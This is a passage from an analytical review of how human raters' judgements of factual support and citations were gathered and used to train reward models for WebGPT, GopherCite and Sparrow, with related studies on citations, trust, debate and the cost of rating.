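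Some ways of improving ratings may make one-sided answers harder to notice. Menick and colleagues warn that common data-cleaning methods can reduce a range of opinions to the majority view. Their project selected raters who agreed with the researchers and, for some results, decided by majority vote. Both methods are sensible ways to deal with careless mistakes, but if one of three raters objects that an answer takes sides, a majority vote discards that objection.

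An opposing model could at least point out that people dispute the claim. Menick and colleagues expect this to help only somewhat, and say the problem will probably need dedicated research into both its social and technical sides.

### Claims that no short quote can establish

The opposite problem is a true answer that a short quote can't support. Menick and colleagues give the example "No US President was ever an AI researcher". To support it directly, a model would have to list every president's occupations. They also give the example that less than 30% of Wikipedia articles about plants contain the word "foam". Someone could count the articles, but probably no page gives the result.

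Other claims need several pieces of evidence, or an argument that connects them. GopherCite could use only one quote per answer, and Sparrow one passage at a time. WebGPT could attach several references, but these don't supply the connecting argument.

Glaese and colleagues acknowledge that a test based on evidence rules out some true statements, and they defend it as cautious and practical for raters. That is reasonable when the alternative is to accept unsupported claims. But the test also makes training favour answers somebody has already written down, including false ones, over answers that a careful person could work out.

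For claims that something never happened, Menick and colleagues suggest reversing the burden of proof. A second model searches for a counterexample, and the claim counts as supported if the model finds none. One president who had worked on AI would be enough to refute the first example. However, a false claim still counts as supported if the search misses the counterexample. The method also doesn't work for the claim about plants, because finding one article that contains "foam", or even fifty, doesn't establish the percentage. Menick and colleagues say that statistical claims need stronger procedures but don't specify any.

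### Tests of evidence and argument on both sides

All three projects proposed some form of debate, in which AI models argue for and against a claim and a person decides. Nakano and colleagues suggested training models to find evidence on both sides. In the supplement example, an opposing model would earn reward by finding the eight trials that the first model left out. The first model would then gain less reward by omitting them, because a quote that an opponent can easily answer is less likely to persuade the rater.

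None of the three projects tested this. Glaese and colleagues describe the early evidence from other researchers as mixed. Saunders and colleagues (2022) found that model-written criticisms helped people notice flaws in summaries. Parrish and colleagues (2022), however, found that showing people explanations did not make them more accurate.

Later results are also mixed. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, seeing arguments for both sides did not make raters more accurate. In the study by Si and colleagues, it helped more than a single explanation only when that explanation was wrong.

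*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a more favourable result. People with either mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 judged factual claims about it before and after hearing from AI models. Some watched two models argue for opposite answers, while others heard from a single AI adviser that argued for the right answer half the time. Accuracy rose by 6.9%, to 70.1%, with the debate and fell by 1.3% with the single adviser.

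The single adviser resembles a model that picks its own evidence, but it was wrong half the time, far more often than a useful model would be. People who simply believed it would be misled about as often as they were helped. An adviser that was right 90% of the time might well beat a debate. The result is therefore most relevant to questions on which a model is unreliable, which are also where raters most need help.

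Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that debate helped people correct their judgements but did not help weaker AI models do so. Results from AI judges may therefore not apply to human raters, or vice versa.

These experiments are a better guide to the value of opposing arguments than of opposing quotes. A debater can win through skill as well as evidence, as ChatGPT sometimes did in the study by Si and colleagues. Listing the quotes for and against a claim would reduce that risk and preserve the benefit that Jain and colleagues saw when raters had to reach their own verdict.

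But two lists of quotes would not have helped with "wings", because an opponent would have had nothing to quote. They could also make a settled question look open, since a determined search will find a page that disputes almost any claim. Because an opponent who must attack every claim will attack true ones too, a test of two-sided evidence needs to measure both how many errors raters catch and how many correct answers they wrongly reject.

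## Do raters favour citations that do not support the answer?

A misleading quote can fool even a rater who reads it carefully, and citations can sway a rater who never reads them if she treats a row of links as a sign that the answer is well researched. A citation here means a link or numbered marker that points to a web page. Unlike GopherCite's quotes, it usually doesn't show the evidence on screen, so the rater has to open the page to check the claim.

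People tend to prefer answers with more citations, even when the citations don't support the claims. It is less clear that the citations themselves cause the preference. In one experiment, adding citations raised people's trust slightly, but in another, adding sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers.

### Votes for answers with more citations

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 12,000 votes from a public website where people compare chatbots that search the web. A user asked a question, saw answers from two unnamed models with clickable citations, and could vote for the better one. The voters were ordinary users rather than paid raters, and the site didn't ask them whether the citations supported the answers.

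The analysis starts from the same kind of formula as a reward model. Each chatbot has an overall strength, $s$, and the difference in strength predicts which one wins. The researchers then added a term for the difference, $d$, between the two answers in some feature, such as the number of citations:

$$\ln\frac{P(A \text{ wins})}{P(B \text{ wins})} = s_A - s_B + \beta d$$

The coefficient $\beta$ measures how strongly the feature is associated with winning. The table's last column converts $\beta$ into the chance that an answer wins when it has one unit more of the feature than its rival, on the researchers' normalised scale, and the two chatbots are equally strong.

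| Feature | Coefficient | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.334 | 58% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Claims with a supporting citation | 0.285 | 57% |
| Claims with an irrelevant citation | 0.273 | 57% |
| Claims with a contradicting citation | Not significant | – |

The last three rows come from a smaller sample of 780 conversations. The researchers downloaded more than 20,000 cited pages. They used an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to split the answers into claims and label each cited page as supporting, irrelevant to or contradicting the claim. Human experts checked some of the labels.

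Irrelevant citations correlated with votes almost as strongly as supporting ones did. Miroyan and colleagues conclude that the presence of citations may influence users even when the citations do not support the claims, but they describe their analysis as purely correlational.

The study design rules out some other explanations. The site hid the chatbots' names and randomised which answer appeared on the left. It also varied the format of the citations at random, which made no significant difference to votes. The strength terms in the analysis account for some chatbots being better overall.

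Answer length is harder to rule out as an explanation. Longer answers won more votes and have room for more citations of every kind, so the estimates for supporting and irrelevant citations partly reflect length unless the analysis controlled for it.

The analysis also counted claims together with their citations. An answer with three extra irrelevant citations may also make three extra claims, and a user might like those claims without looking at the links. Miroyan and colleagues note that the number of citations may correlate with an answer's accuracy and coverage.

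The "irrelevant" label was also broad. It included pages on a loosely related subject and claims that went slightly beyond what the page said. A user who opened one of those pages might still have thought it supported the claim.

Users' votes also varied with the type of source cited. With the number of citations held constant, answers that cited technology sites, blogs or social media did slightly better, and answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse. In one example, the losing answer cited Wikipedia for a question about sports news, while the winner cited a news outlet with more recent information. When users wanted practical guidance, such as help with debugging, the number of citations had no significant effect on votes.

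In a separate test on a general chat site, the researchers hid the citations to avoid biasing the votes. Gemini 2.5 Pro won 143 votes with web search and 156 without it, with 245 ties. On the search site, where citations were visible, chatbots with search beat Gemini 2.5 Pro without search by 126 votes to 90, with 99 ties. Visible citations could have helped, but the users' questions and the competing models also differed between the two tests.

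### Random citations and trust

To isolate the effect of citations, an experiment has to add them without changing the answer. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) did this in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. They had 303 people each ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own, and randomly assigned each person to see zero, one or five citations with every answer.

After ChatGPT had written an answer, the researchers' software searched Google for matching pages and attached the top results as citations. For some participants, it replaced these with links from other people's questions. Participants then rated how much they trusted each answer on a scale from 1 to 10.

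Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The increase over no citations was statistically significant but small, about a sixth of the usual spread in ratings. The difference between one citation and five was not significant, which counts against the idea that people trust an answer more the more links it has.

After adjusting for age, education and other personal details, real citations raised trust by 0.39 points compared with answers without citations. Random citations scored 0.27 points lower than real ones, or about 0.13 points higher than answers without citations. Ding and colleagues say that even random citations increased trust, but their regression doesn't directly test that difference. Their tests also treated the 3,040 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten, so the results look more certain than they are.

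Participants could check a citation by moving the mouse over its number, which displayed the web address. The researchers recorded this movement but not whether anyone read the page. Participants checked citations on 193 of 1,976 answers, or about 10%. They were more likely to check at least once if they saw five citations per answer (59 of 101 people) than if they saw one (24 of 96).

People checked too few citations for checking to easily explain why random citations scored lower than real ones. If only the checked answers lost trust, each would have had to lose about 2.7 points to pull the average down by 0.27. But checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, and people who checked a random citation didn't trust later answers significantly less. Some of the gap between real and random citations may therefore be due to chance differences between the groups.

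People gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. Ding and colleagues think this is because people check what they already doubt, although seeing an odd web address could also reduce trust. Checked answers with random citations were no more trusted than answers with no citations, so any trust that a random citation added seems to have disappeared once someone checked it.

Sparrow's raters also reported more trust in a system that showed evidence. After each of the 200 conversations in the correctness audit, they rated how trustworthy the AI was. They chose "trustworthy" or "very trustworthy" for 69% of conversations with Sparrow and 54% with the baseline. Glaese and colleagues had participants talk to both systems in turn and set a minimum response time of six seconds so that a faster system wouldn't have an advantage.

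As in the audit, we can't isolate the effect of evidence because Sparrow had extra training. Unlike the baseline, Sparrow also selected each reply from eight candidates. Its replies were true more often, so the extra trust may have been justified. To isolate the effect of evidence, a study would need to show people the same Sparrow replies with and without it.

### Sources that helped people reject wrong answers

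Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found that sources can reduce over-reliance. They gave 308 people eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, and showed them an answer to each from an invented AI system called Theta. The researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong.

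Theta was right on four of the eight questions, but participants weren't told this. Each person saw one correct and one wrong answer in each of four formats: the answer alone, with an explanation, with links to sources, and with both. Participants could open the links but were asked not to do their own search.

Sources made people more likely to agree with Theta's correct answers and less likely to agree with its wrong ones, while explanations made them more likely to agree with both. This is good evidence that sources can do more than make an answer look trustworthy.

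When sources or explanations were present, people were also more confident in their own answers, rated Theta's justification more highly and were less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. These are some of the effects that Ding and colleagues would expect.

The two experiments don't necessarily conflict, because someone can trust answers with citations more on average and still reject more of the wrong ones. Kim and colleagues also asked people to answer a factual question correctly, which gave them a reason to open the links. Ding and colleagues asked only how much people trusted an answer, and many participants may have had no reason to doubt it.

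In an earlier study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and maths questions. Checking sources sometimes helped people correct its mistakes. One question involved doubling grains of rice on each square of a Go board, and ChatGPT used the wrong board size. A participant first accepted its answer, then checked the sources and corrected it. Overall, people who checked sources reached the right answer despite ChatGPT's mistake in seven cases, but gave its wrong answer in four others.

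These results suggest that sources help when people use them, but they don't show how often paid raters would do so. Kim and colleagues cite other research in which users of an AI search tool rarely clicked on the links, and raters working quickly may do the same.

### Measuring citations separately from usefulness

The harm from trusting citations too readily depends partly on how many of them are bad. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, had 34 raters check answers from four AI search engines in early 2023. They used two measures:

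- **Citation recall** is the share of sentences about the world that their citations fully support.
- **Citation precision** is the share of citations that support the sentence they are attached to.

Here is an invented three-sentence answer to the question "Why do cats purr?"

| Sentence | Citations | Is the sentence fully supported? |
|---|---|---|
| Cats purr by moving muscles in the throat. | Page A says this. | Yes |
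| They purr when they are content and when they are injured. | Page B covers only contented cats, and page C only injured ones. | Yes, by the two pages together |
| Purring also helps their bones to heal. | Page D is about cat food. | No |

Citations fully support two of the three sentences, so recall is 67%. Pages B and C each support only part of the second sentence, but both count towards precision because together they support all of it. Three of the four citations count, so precision is 75%.

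Attaching ten irrelevant links to the first sentence would leave recall at 67% but reduce precision to 3 out of 14, or 21%. A rater impressed by the number of links would miss this drop unless they checked each one.

Liu and colleagues tested each search engine on 1,450 questions. On average, recall was 51.5% and precision was 74.5%. Raters judged usefulness separately, rating on a five-point scale how much they agreed that the answer was helpful and informative.

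| Search engine | Recall | Precision | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

YouChat had the worst citations on both measures and the highest usefulness rating. Liu and colleagues report a very strong negative correlation (−0.96) between citation precision and usefulness. But the four averages in the table give the same figure, so the correlation rests on only four data points, and the usefulness ratings differed by less than a third of a point.

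Liu and colleagues hid the citations until raters had judged usefulness, so this result doesn't show that bad citations attracted raters. They think copying explains it, because a search engine that copies closely from its sources gets high precision, but the copied text may not answer the question. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied accurate statements about biological evolution.

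The result does show the risk of collecting only overall ratings. A developer choosing among these four systems by rated usefulness alone would have picked the one with the worst citations.

### Would a compulsory support question help?

Asking raters whether each citation supports its claim would probably reduce the appeal of plainly irrelevant ones. GopherCite's raters, who had to consider support, rejected nearly all answers shown with a random sentence, but accepted about half when the quote was chosen for its similar wording. The question may therefore be less effective against citations that almost support a claim. The Search Arena study counted some of these as "irrelevant".

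The wording of the question also matters. Kim and colleagues asked people whether Theta's response offered good justification for its answer, and ratings rose when sources were present. Ratings on such a general question could reflect how impressive the sources look. Asking whether one page supports one claim gives raters something specific to check. Raters also need the relevant passage on the screen, because otherwise they can answer "yes" without opening the link.

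None of these studies tested whether requiring raters to answer a question about factual support reduces the influence of irrelevant citations. The Search Arena voters and the participants in the study by Ding and colleagues did not have to answer such a question. All of GopherCite's and Sparrow's raters did, so neither project had a comparison group.

Glaese and colleagues report that Sparrow's reward model gave lower scores to replies with unnecessary or low-quality evidence, as one would expect if raters had marked such replies down. But the researchers also trained the reward model directly on judgements of support, so its scores don't show how asking about support affected raters' preferences.

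In their main preference tests, Glaese and colleagues also had raters compare three replies instead of two. With only two, raters might have favoured the reply with evidence, or the one lacking it, instead of judging both carefully.

A direct test would add irrelevant links to randomly chosen answers and require only half of the raters to judge support before choosing the answer they prefer. If judging support first works, the added links should win fewer votes from those raters than from the others.

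Developers could also hide the citations while raters judge usefulness, as Liu and colleagues did. This prevents the links from influencing that rating, but raters also can't check the evidence, so they may give a high usefulness score to a false answer that they would have rejected after reading the source.

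## How were the factual ratings used in training?

WebGPT's raters could mark whether each claim was supported, but the project trained its reward model only on their final choice between two answers. GopherCite and Sparrow trained their reward models on both raters' preferences and their judgements of support, though neither project reports how much the support judgements improved the finished system's answers.

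### WebGPT kept only the final rating

Nakano and colleagues reduced each comparison to a single number, $y$. It is 1 if the rater preferred answer A, 0 if she preferred B, and 0.5 if she called a tie. Training reduces this loss, where $P$ is the reward model's predicted chance that A wins:

$$L_{\text{pref}} = -\left[\,y \ln P + (1-y)\ln(1-P)\,\right]$$

If the reward model scores A one point above B, $P$ is about 73%. The loss is then 0.31 if the rater preferred A and 1.31 if she preferred B. In the second case, training adjusts the gap between the two scores almost three times as strongly.

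The marks for individual claims, the source ratings and the comparison of unsupported information are not in this formula, so they could affect training only by changing the rater's final choice. The instructions encouraged this by listing unsupported information first among the things to consider. But if a rater noticed an unsupported claim and still preferred the answer containing it, the reward model was trained to favour that answer.

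The project also merged "much better" with "better". If one rater strongly rejects an answer for inventing a drug dose and another mildly rejects one for being clumsy, both comparisons give the same $y$. The score gap therefore reflects how often raters prefer one kind of answer, not how strongly. Merging the two labels may have removed some noise, since raters probably disagreed about what counts as "much" better, but it also removed a possible sign of serious errors.

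Nakano and colleagues tried to use the other ratings by adding an auxiliary loss, which trained the reward model to predict those ratings alongside the preference. They hoped that learning one task would help with the other, but it did not significantly improve the reward model's accuracy on comparisons held back from training.

This is weak evidence against using factual ratings. Raters could skip most of the procedure 90% of the time, so many comparisons probably had no claim marks to learn from. Even doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by only about 1.8%, so extra labels on the same comparisons were unlikely to add much. Accuracy here also means predicting the rater's final choice, so a reward model could get better at penalising unsupported claims without becoming more accurate, especially if raters often overlooked such claims. Nakano and colleagues still called the approach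 promising.

### GopherCite trained on support in several ways

Menick and colleagues gave the preference and the factual judgement equal weight in the reward model's loss:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}L_{\text{pref}} + \tfrac{1}{2}L_{\text{sup}}, \qquad L_{\text{sup}} = -\left[\,z \ln p + (1-z)\ln(1-p)\,\right]$$

Here $z$ is 1 if an answer is both supported and plausible, and 0 otherwise, while $p$ is the reward model's predicted probability that $z$ is 1. Because there is only one label, the loss does not distinguish unsupported answers from implausible ones. "Castleford", which was plausible but unsupported, and the strawberry answer, which was supported but implausible, are both labelled 0.

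Training averages the losses rather than the scores. The factual label therefore affects what the reward model learns, but the system still chooses among candidate answers by their reward scores and can choose one with a low $p$.

The factual judgements also affected training through the preferences, because raters had to prefer an answer with both ticks over one without. When Menick and colleagues trained the answering model to imitate examples, they used only answers with both ticks, 5,151 in total.

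About 5,800 of the project's 33,000 comparisons came from converting FEVER, a public fact-checking dataset in which people had sorted claims into supported and refuted. In some of these pairs, the two answers were identical but one had a supporting quote and the other had random sentences, so the reward model could predict the preferred answer only by using the quotes. The researchers rated 50 of the converted comparisons themselves and agreed with the automatic preference 87% of the time.

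On the Natural Questions test, the supported and plausible rate was 50.4% when the model trained on examples gave its first answer, and 80.0% when the finished reward model picked the best of 64 answers. Menick and colleagues also had the system reply "I don't know" whenever the best score fell below a threshold. When it answered only the 70% of questions with the highest scores, this rate rose above 90% on Natural Questions and above 80% on ELI5.

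These gains show that the score tracked raters' judgements of support. Menick and colleagues did not report results for a reward model trained without the auxiliary loss, so it is unclear whether that loss was responsible. The preference rule alone might have produced much of the effect.

### Why the reward model cannot detect omitted context

GopherCite's reward model saw the quote, $e$, but not the rest of the page, $D$. For a question $q$ and an answer $a$, the score is therefore:

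$$r = r(q, a, e), \quad \text{not} \quad r(q, a, e, D)$$

Suppose a user asks whether the town museum is free. The model answers "Yes" and quotes a page that says "Entry to the museum is free." The next sentence on the page is "This offer ended in 2019." The reward model gives this answer the same score it would give if the page ended after the quote.

More ratings of the same kind would not fix this, because the rater also saw only the quote. She would have marked the answer as supported, and a reward model that predicted that rating would be accurate. Giving the reward model the whole page wouldn't help much either if the raters still saw only the quote. Their labels would not depend on whether the next sentence contradicted the answer, so the reward model would learn to ignore that sentence. To penalise this kind of omission, a developer needs labels from a person or system that has read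 the surrounding text.

### Sparrow's loss function

Sparrow's raters chose from several replies instead of two, so Glaese and colleagues used a more general preference loss. With the sign that a loss needs (the paper's printed formula leaves out a minus), it is:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{class}} - (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{e^{r_b}}{\sum_i e^{r_i}}\right] + \beta\left(\sum_i r_i\right)^2$$

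The middle term is the preference loss, where $r_b$ is the score of the reply the rater chose and the sum covers every reply in the comparison. With two replies, it is the same as WebGPT's loss except for ties. $L_{\text{class}}$ is the loss for predicting whether a reply with evidence is supported and plausible, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. GopherCite weights the two losses equally, so $\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}$. The last term keeps scores centred on zero.

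The zero point matters because a comparison usually doesn't measure absolute quality. If a rater has to choose between two fabricated replies, the chosen one's score goes up. Sparrow's raters could instead mark every reply as bad. Training then treated the comparison as though an imaginary reply with a score of zero had beaten them all, which pushed their scores below zero. Glaese and colleagues also added a reply from an unrelated conversation to each comparison to penalise off-topic replies.

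The Sparrow paper reports that two auxiliary losses improved preference modelling, one for supported and plausible replies and one for comparisons in which every reply was bad. Its appendix on reward modelling gives the formula but not the size of the improvement, and it doesn't separate the effects of the two losses. The result therefore doesn't contradict WebGPT's finding of no significant gain. Sparrow may have benefited more because its raters had to judge support for every reply with evidence, or most of the improvement may have come from the loss for comparisons in which every reply was bad.

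Sparrow wasn't trained on all its factual ratings either. Glaese and colleagues say they used only the preference data to teach it when to show evidence, so they seem to have used raters' answers to "Should the AI search the internet to support its response?" only for evaluation.

### How Sparrow decided whether to show evidence

The best version of Sparrow wrote eight candidate replies to each message. Four used no evidence. For the other four, it wrote two search queries, took two results from each, and wrote one reply per result. The user saw the candidate with the highest value of:

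$$R = \frac{e^{r}}{e^{r}+e^{\bar r}}\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} g_i\right)^{1/n}$$

The first factor compares the reply's preference score, $r$, with the average score, $\bar r$, and can be read as the chance that a rater would prefer this reply to an average one. Each $g_i$ is the predicted probability that the reply obeys one of Sparrow's rules, such as the rule against giving medical advice.

Suppose a user asks for the radius of the Earth, and the best reply with evidence scores one point above average, while the best reply without evidence scores 0.2 points above average. The first factor is then 0.73 for the reply with evidence and 0.55 for the reply without it. If both are equally likely to obey the rules, Sparrow shows the reply with evidence. For "How are you?", the reply without evidence should score higher.

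Sparrow had no separate step for deciding whether a claim needed a source. It showed evidence when a reply with evidence scored highest. If all the search results were poor, an unsourced reply could score highest even though the question called for a source. If raters liked unnecessary citations, replies containing them would score higher too.

The reward model also influenced the searches. Glaese and colleagues cut some training examples short after the search query or the search result, so the reward model learned to predict from a query alone whether raters would prefer the eventual reply. Reinforcement learning then rewarded queries that were predicted to lead to a preferred reply.

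Using the reward model to choose among eight candidates raised the supported and plausible rate from 57% to 76% for the version trained only on examples. For the version with instructions but no extra training, the rate barely changed (70% to 71%), but it provided evidence in 88% of the turns that needed it, up from 70%.

### Three ways to combine preference and support

Suppose a user asks why flamingos stand on one leg. Answer A gives three reasons in lively prose, but its quote supports only two of them. Answer B gives one reason, and its quote fully supports it. A reward model gives A a preference score of 1.0 and B a score of 0.4. It puts the probability of being supported at 0.3 for A and 0.9 for B.

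A developer could use the preference score alone, add a weighted support score to it ($r + wp$), or rule out any answer whose probability of being supported is below 0.5.

| Method | Answer A | Answer B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall preference alone | 1.0 | 0.4 | A |
| Weighted sum, $w = 0.5$ | 1.15 | 0.85 | A |
| Weighted sum, $w = 2$ | 1.6 | 2.2 | B |
| An unsupported answer cannot win | Ruled out | 0.4 | B |

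**Overall preference alone** is the simplest method and the only one that needs no factual labels. It works if raters already give factual support enough weight when they choose. Here they evidently like A's extra detail more than they mind the missing source.

With a **weighted sum**, the result depends on $w$, and the two answers tie when $w = 1$. At that weight, going from certainly unsupported to certainly supported adds one point, the same as a lead that wins 73% of comparisons. The developer can't determine from raters' choices whether that is the right penalty for an unsupported claim. The penalty should probably be higher for a question about medicines than for one about flamingos.

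With the rule against unsupported answers, developers don't have to decide how much a lack of support should count against an answer. But like WebGPT's priorities taken literally, the rule can favour a sourced answer that doesn't address the question. GopherCite's instructions avoided this by also requiring the answer to be plausible. Developers also have to decide what happens when every candidate fails, and the obvious choice is to answer "I don't know".

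A strict rule can also let unsupported answers through when the system picks from many candidates. Suppose 20 of 64 candidates are unsupported and the reward model has a 10% chance of wrongly passing each one. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is about 88%. If unsupported answers tend to be more appealing, one of them may well have the highest preference score among those that passed.

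GopherCite applied the rule to the ratings, not to the final selection, so B would have won the comparison. But the reward model learned from many such choices to produce a single score, and on a new question an answer's style could still outweigh its lack of support. Sparrow's formula multiplies a reply's score by the $n$th root of the product of its rule probabilities, where $n$ is the number of rules. Taking the root softens the penalty for breaking a rule. With 23 rules, a reply with a 1% chance of obeying one rule and a 100% chance of obeying the rest would keep about 82% of its score.

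### Later preference data built around sources

Two projects from 2025 built preference data for models that answer from retrieved documents. Both used AI models instead of human raters to label the answers.

In *RAG-Reward*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o3-mini compare pairs of answers on hallucination, comprehensiveness, verbosity and, for one of the three datasets, attribution to sources. They instructed it to give more weight to hallucination and comprehensiveness when choosing an overall winner, but left the exact trade-off to the model. These comparisons produced 35,000 training pairs.

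Several existing reward models that scored above 90% on tests of chat, safety and reasoning scored below 80% on these pairs, while the new reward model scored above 80%. But o3-mini had also labelled the test pairs, and human annotators agreed with its labels only 81% of the time in a sample of 300, so the score mainly measures how well the reward model reproduces o3-mini's labels. The definition of hallucination is also based on support rather than truth, so an answer should follow a retrieved document even when the document contradicts the model's internal knowledge.

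*RAGferee*, by Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues, used a strict rule to choose winning and losing responses. When the documents contained an answer, the winning response had to be both relevant and factually accurate according to those documents. The losing response was either irrelevant, or relevant but inaccurate. When the documents did not contain an answer, the winning response admitted this and the losing response tried to answer anyway.

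Coman and colleagues trained reward models on just 4,000 of these pairs. On a benchmark of 2,000 comparisons, where guessing would score 50%, their best model scored 75.2% and the best general-purpose reward model of the same type scored 59.7%. The gap was largest on questions the documents couldn't answer, where their model correctly favoured the refusal 81.6% of the time, compared with 23.2% for the general-purpose model.

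The same RAGferee model did worse than one of the general-purpose models on the completeness of summaries, scoring 65.3% against 72.9%. Coman and colleagues built their pairs from questions and answers, which may explain the weaker result, but the rule also gave no direct credit for completeness.

Unlike GopherCite's reward model, RAGferee's takes the retrieved documents as input along with the answer. When Coman and colleagues trained it without the documents, the best model's accuracy fell from about 75% to 56.9%. A reward model given the documents could learn to penalise the museum answer if they include the sentence about the offer ending, but it couldn't detect evidence that the search missed.

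## What does checking cost in time, money and effort?

WebGPT's raters took about ten minutes on average to compare two answers. At that pace, the project's 21,548 comparisons would have taken about 3,600 hours (21,548 × 10 ÷ 60), a total that Nakano and colleagues did not publish. GopherCite's and Sparrow's developers published no task times.

Contractors also wrote 6,209 example answers for WebGPT to imitate, at about 15 minutes each, which adds roughly 1,550 hours. The two jobs together took about 5,100 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work for one person.

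The five most active of the 56 contractors did about half of this work. If hours were divided in the same way as the data, those five worked about 510 hours each, or almost 13 forty-hour weeks, and the other 51 averaged about 50 hours.

| | WebGPT | GopherCite | Sparrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per comparison | About 10 minutes | Not reported | Not reported |
| Pay | By the hour, rate not reported | Paid, rate not reported | At least the local living wage, rate not reported |
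| What raters thought of the work | Survey on enjoyment, repetition and fair pay | Not reported | Survey on exposure to harmful language |

Nakano and colleagues don't give the hourly rate, so these dollar figures are only illustrative. At an assumed $20 an hour, one comparison would cost $3.33, all the comparisons about $72,000, and the example answers another $31,000. Fees to Upwork and Surge AI, which supplied the contractors, would be extra.

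Raters paid by the hour have no reason to rush, unlike most of Anthropic's early raters, who were paid per task. But the developer then pays for slow work as well as careful work, which is one reason to check new raters before giving them much to do.

### The full procedure probably took longer

The ten-minute average covers a mixture of tasks, because for most of the project raters could skip everything but the final rating 90% of the time. Nakano and colleagues don't give separate times for the full and short versions. If one comparison in ten was full and the rest were short, the two times have to satisfy:

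$$0.1 \times \text{full} + 0.9 \times \text{short} = 10 \text{ minutes}$$

The full version took 19 minutes if the short one took 9, or 28 minutes if the short one took 8. Some raters may have filled in the optional parts anyway, which would narrow the gap, but ten minutes is still probably too low for a procedure in which the rater marks every claim. At 19 minutes each, all 21,548 comparisons would have taken about 6,800 hours.

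Training and checking the raters also took time. There was a paid trial, and the roughly 100 shared comparisons used to measure agreement would take one person almost 17 hours at the average pace. If all 56 contractors did them, they would take over 900 hours, but some contractors may only have written example answers. It isn't clear whether the published total includes these repeated comparisons.

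Collecting more ratings soon yields little improvement. In the WebGPT project, doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.8%. At ten minutes per comparison, going from 8,000 to 16,000 takes about 1,300 hours. A developer might reasonably spend those hours on more careful ratings instead, but nobody on the project tested whether that would work better.

### What WebGPT's raters thought of the work

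Nakano and colleagues sent contractors a questionnaire three times, once about writing example answers and twice about comparisons. Contractors said how far they agreed that the instructions were clear, that the task was enjoyable and engaging, that it was repetitive, that the pay was fair, and that they were glad to have done it.

The vast majority of raters enjoyed the task, thought the pay was fair and were glad they had done it, though a significant minority found it repetitive. These results are encouraging for such a demanding job, but there are several reasons to think they overstate how satisfied raters were.

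The survey went only to people who had completed at least 32 tasks, which is more than five hours of comparisons. It therefore excluded anyone who quit during the trial or soon after, and people who disliked the work were probably more likely to quit. The project that asked for the feedback was also paying the respondents.

The sample is also small. Each question has 41 ratings across all three surveys, or fewer than 14 per survey on average, and some contractors answered more than once, so fewer than 41 people took part. The published figures also combine opinions of comparing answers with opinions of writing them, which is a different job.

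Nakano and colleagues asked contractors what shortcuts they had found for doing the task faster. The answers would help show whether raters were reading the references, but the published results cover only the five statements.

### GopherCite's hidden work

Menick and colleagues argue that raters can judge support faster from a quote than from a link to a whole page. This is plausible, because a rater with a link has to find the relevant passage first. Without task times, though, we can't tell how much time GopherCite's quotes saved.

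They also instructed raters that answers which "make you read less are better". Training on these preferences should make future answers quicker to check. But it could also reward quotes that omit the sentence that would have changed the rater's mind.

GopherCite's training data contained about 27,400 comparisons by human raters, excluding examples converted from FEVER. Raters gave more individual ratings than that, because the researchers reduced multiple ratings of the same comparison to a majority verdict. Raters also had to explain each choice in at least seven words, so even one explanation per comparison would come to more than 190,000 words.

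Finding suitable raters took a lot of work. The first round of screening took 2,000 ratings to find 24 raters, or about 83 ratings for each person accepted. The researchers don't give pass rates for later rounds, but if they were the same, building the full pool of 113 raters would have taken about 9,400 ratings, or about a third of the number of comparisons in the training data.

Menick and colleagues saved some work on GopherCite by not having people write its example answers, a method they describe as standard but expensive. Instead, they had the original Gopher model write tens of thousands of candidates and asked raters to pick out the good ones. At WebGPT's pace of 15 minutes per answer, people would have needed almost 1,300 hours to write the 5,151 examples used to train GopherCite. The saving depends on how long raters spent on the candidates they rejected, which the researchers also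 don't report.

### Skipped questions and small test sets

Because GopherCite's raters could skip questions, only 115 of the 307 test questions from Natural Questions (37%) had a rating for every system. In the ELI5 test, 121 of 150 questions did (81%).

A few missing ratings per system can cause a loss this large. The main comparison on Natural Questions covered 11 systems. If each system had ratings for 91% of the questions, and ratings were missing independently, only about 35% of questions would have ratings for all 11. Raters probably skip confusing questions more often, so the real pattern would differ, but a study still loses more questions as it adds systems.

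Losing 192 of the 307 questions made the result less precise. Raters judged 80.0% of GopherCite's answers to the remaining 115 questions both supported and plausible, with a margin of error of plus or minus 6.1 points. With all 307, the margin would have been about 3.8 points. The remaining questions may also have been easier to judge than the ones raters skipped.

Raters need a way to skip a question that makes no sense, since a forced guess would add noise. A developer can send skipped questions to other raters, which costs more, or compare each pair of systems only on questions with ratings for both.

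Failed attention checks also raise the cost. About 85% of GopherCite's raters passed the four-question check, so a project that pays everyone and discards the failures has to buy about 118 ratings to keep 100. Menick and colleagues allowed for this by doubling the number of ratings per answer in the ELI5 test.

These costs limited what both projects could measure. Menick and colleagues used small test sets partly to keep the cost of human evaluation manageable. Nakano and colleagues used human evaluations sparingly when tuning WebGPT's training settings because the evaluations were noisy and expensive. They also put less effort into tuning the smaller models, and reused comparisons from early evaluations as training data to avoid wasting them.

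### Ten answers for each Sparrow comparison

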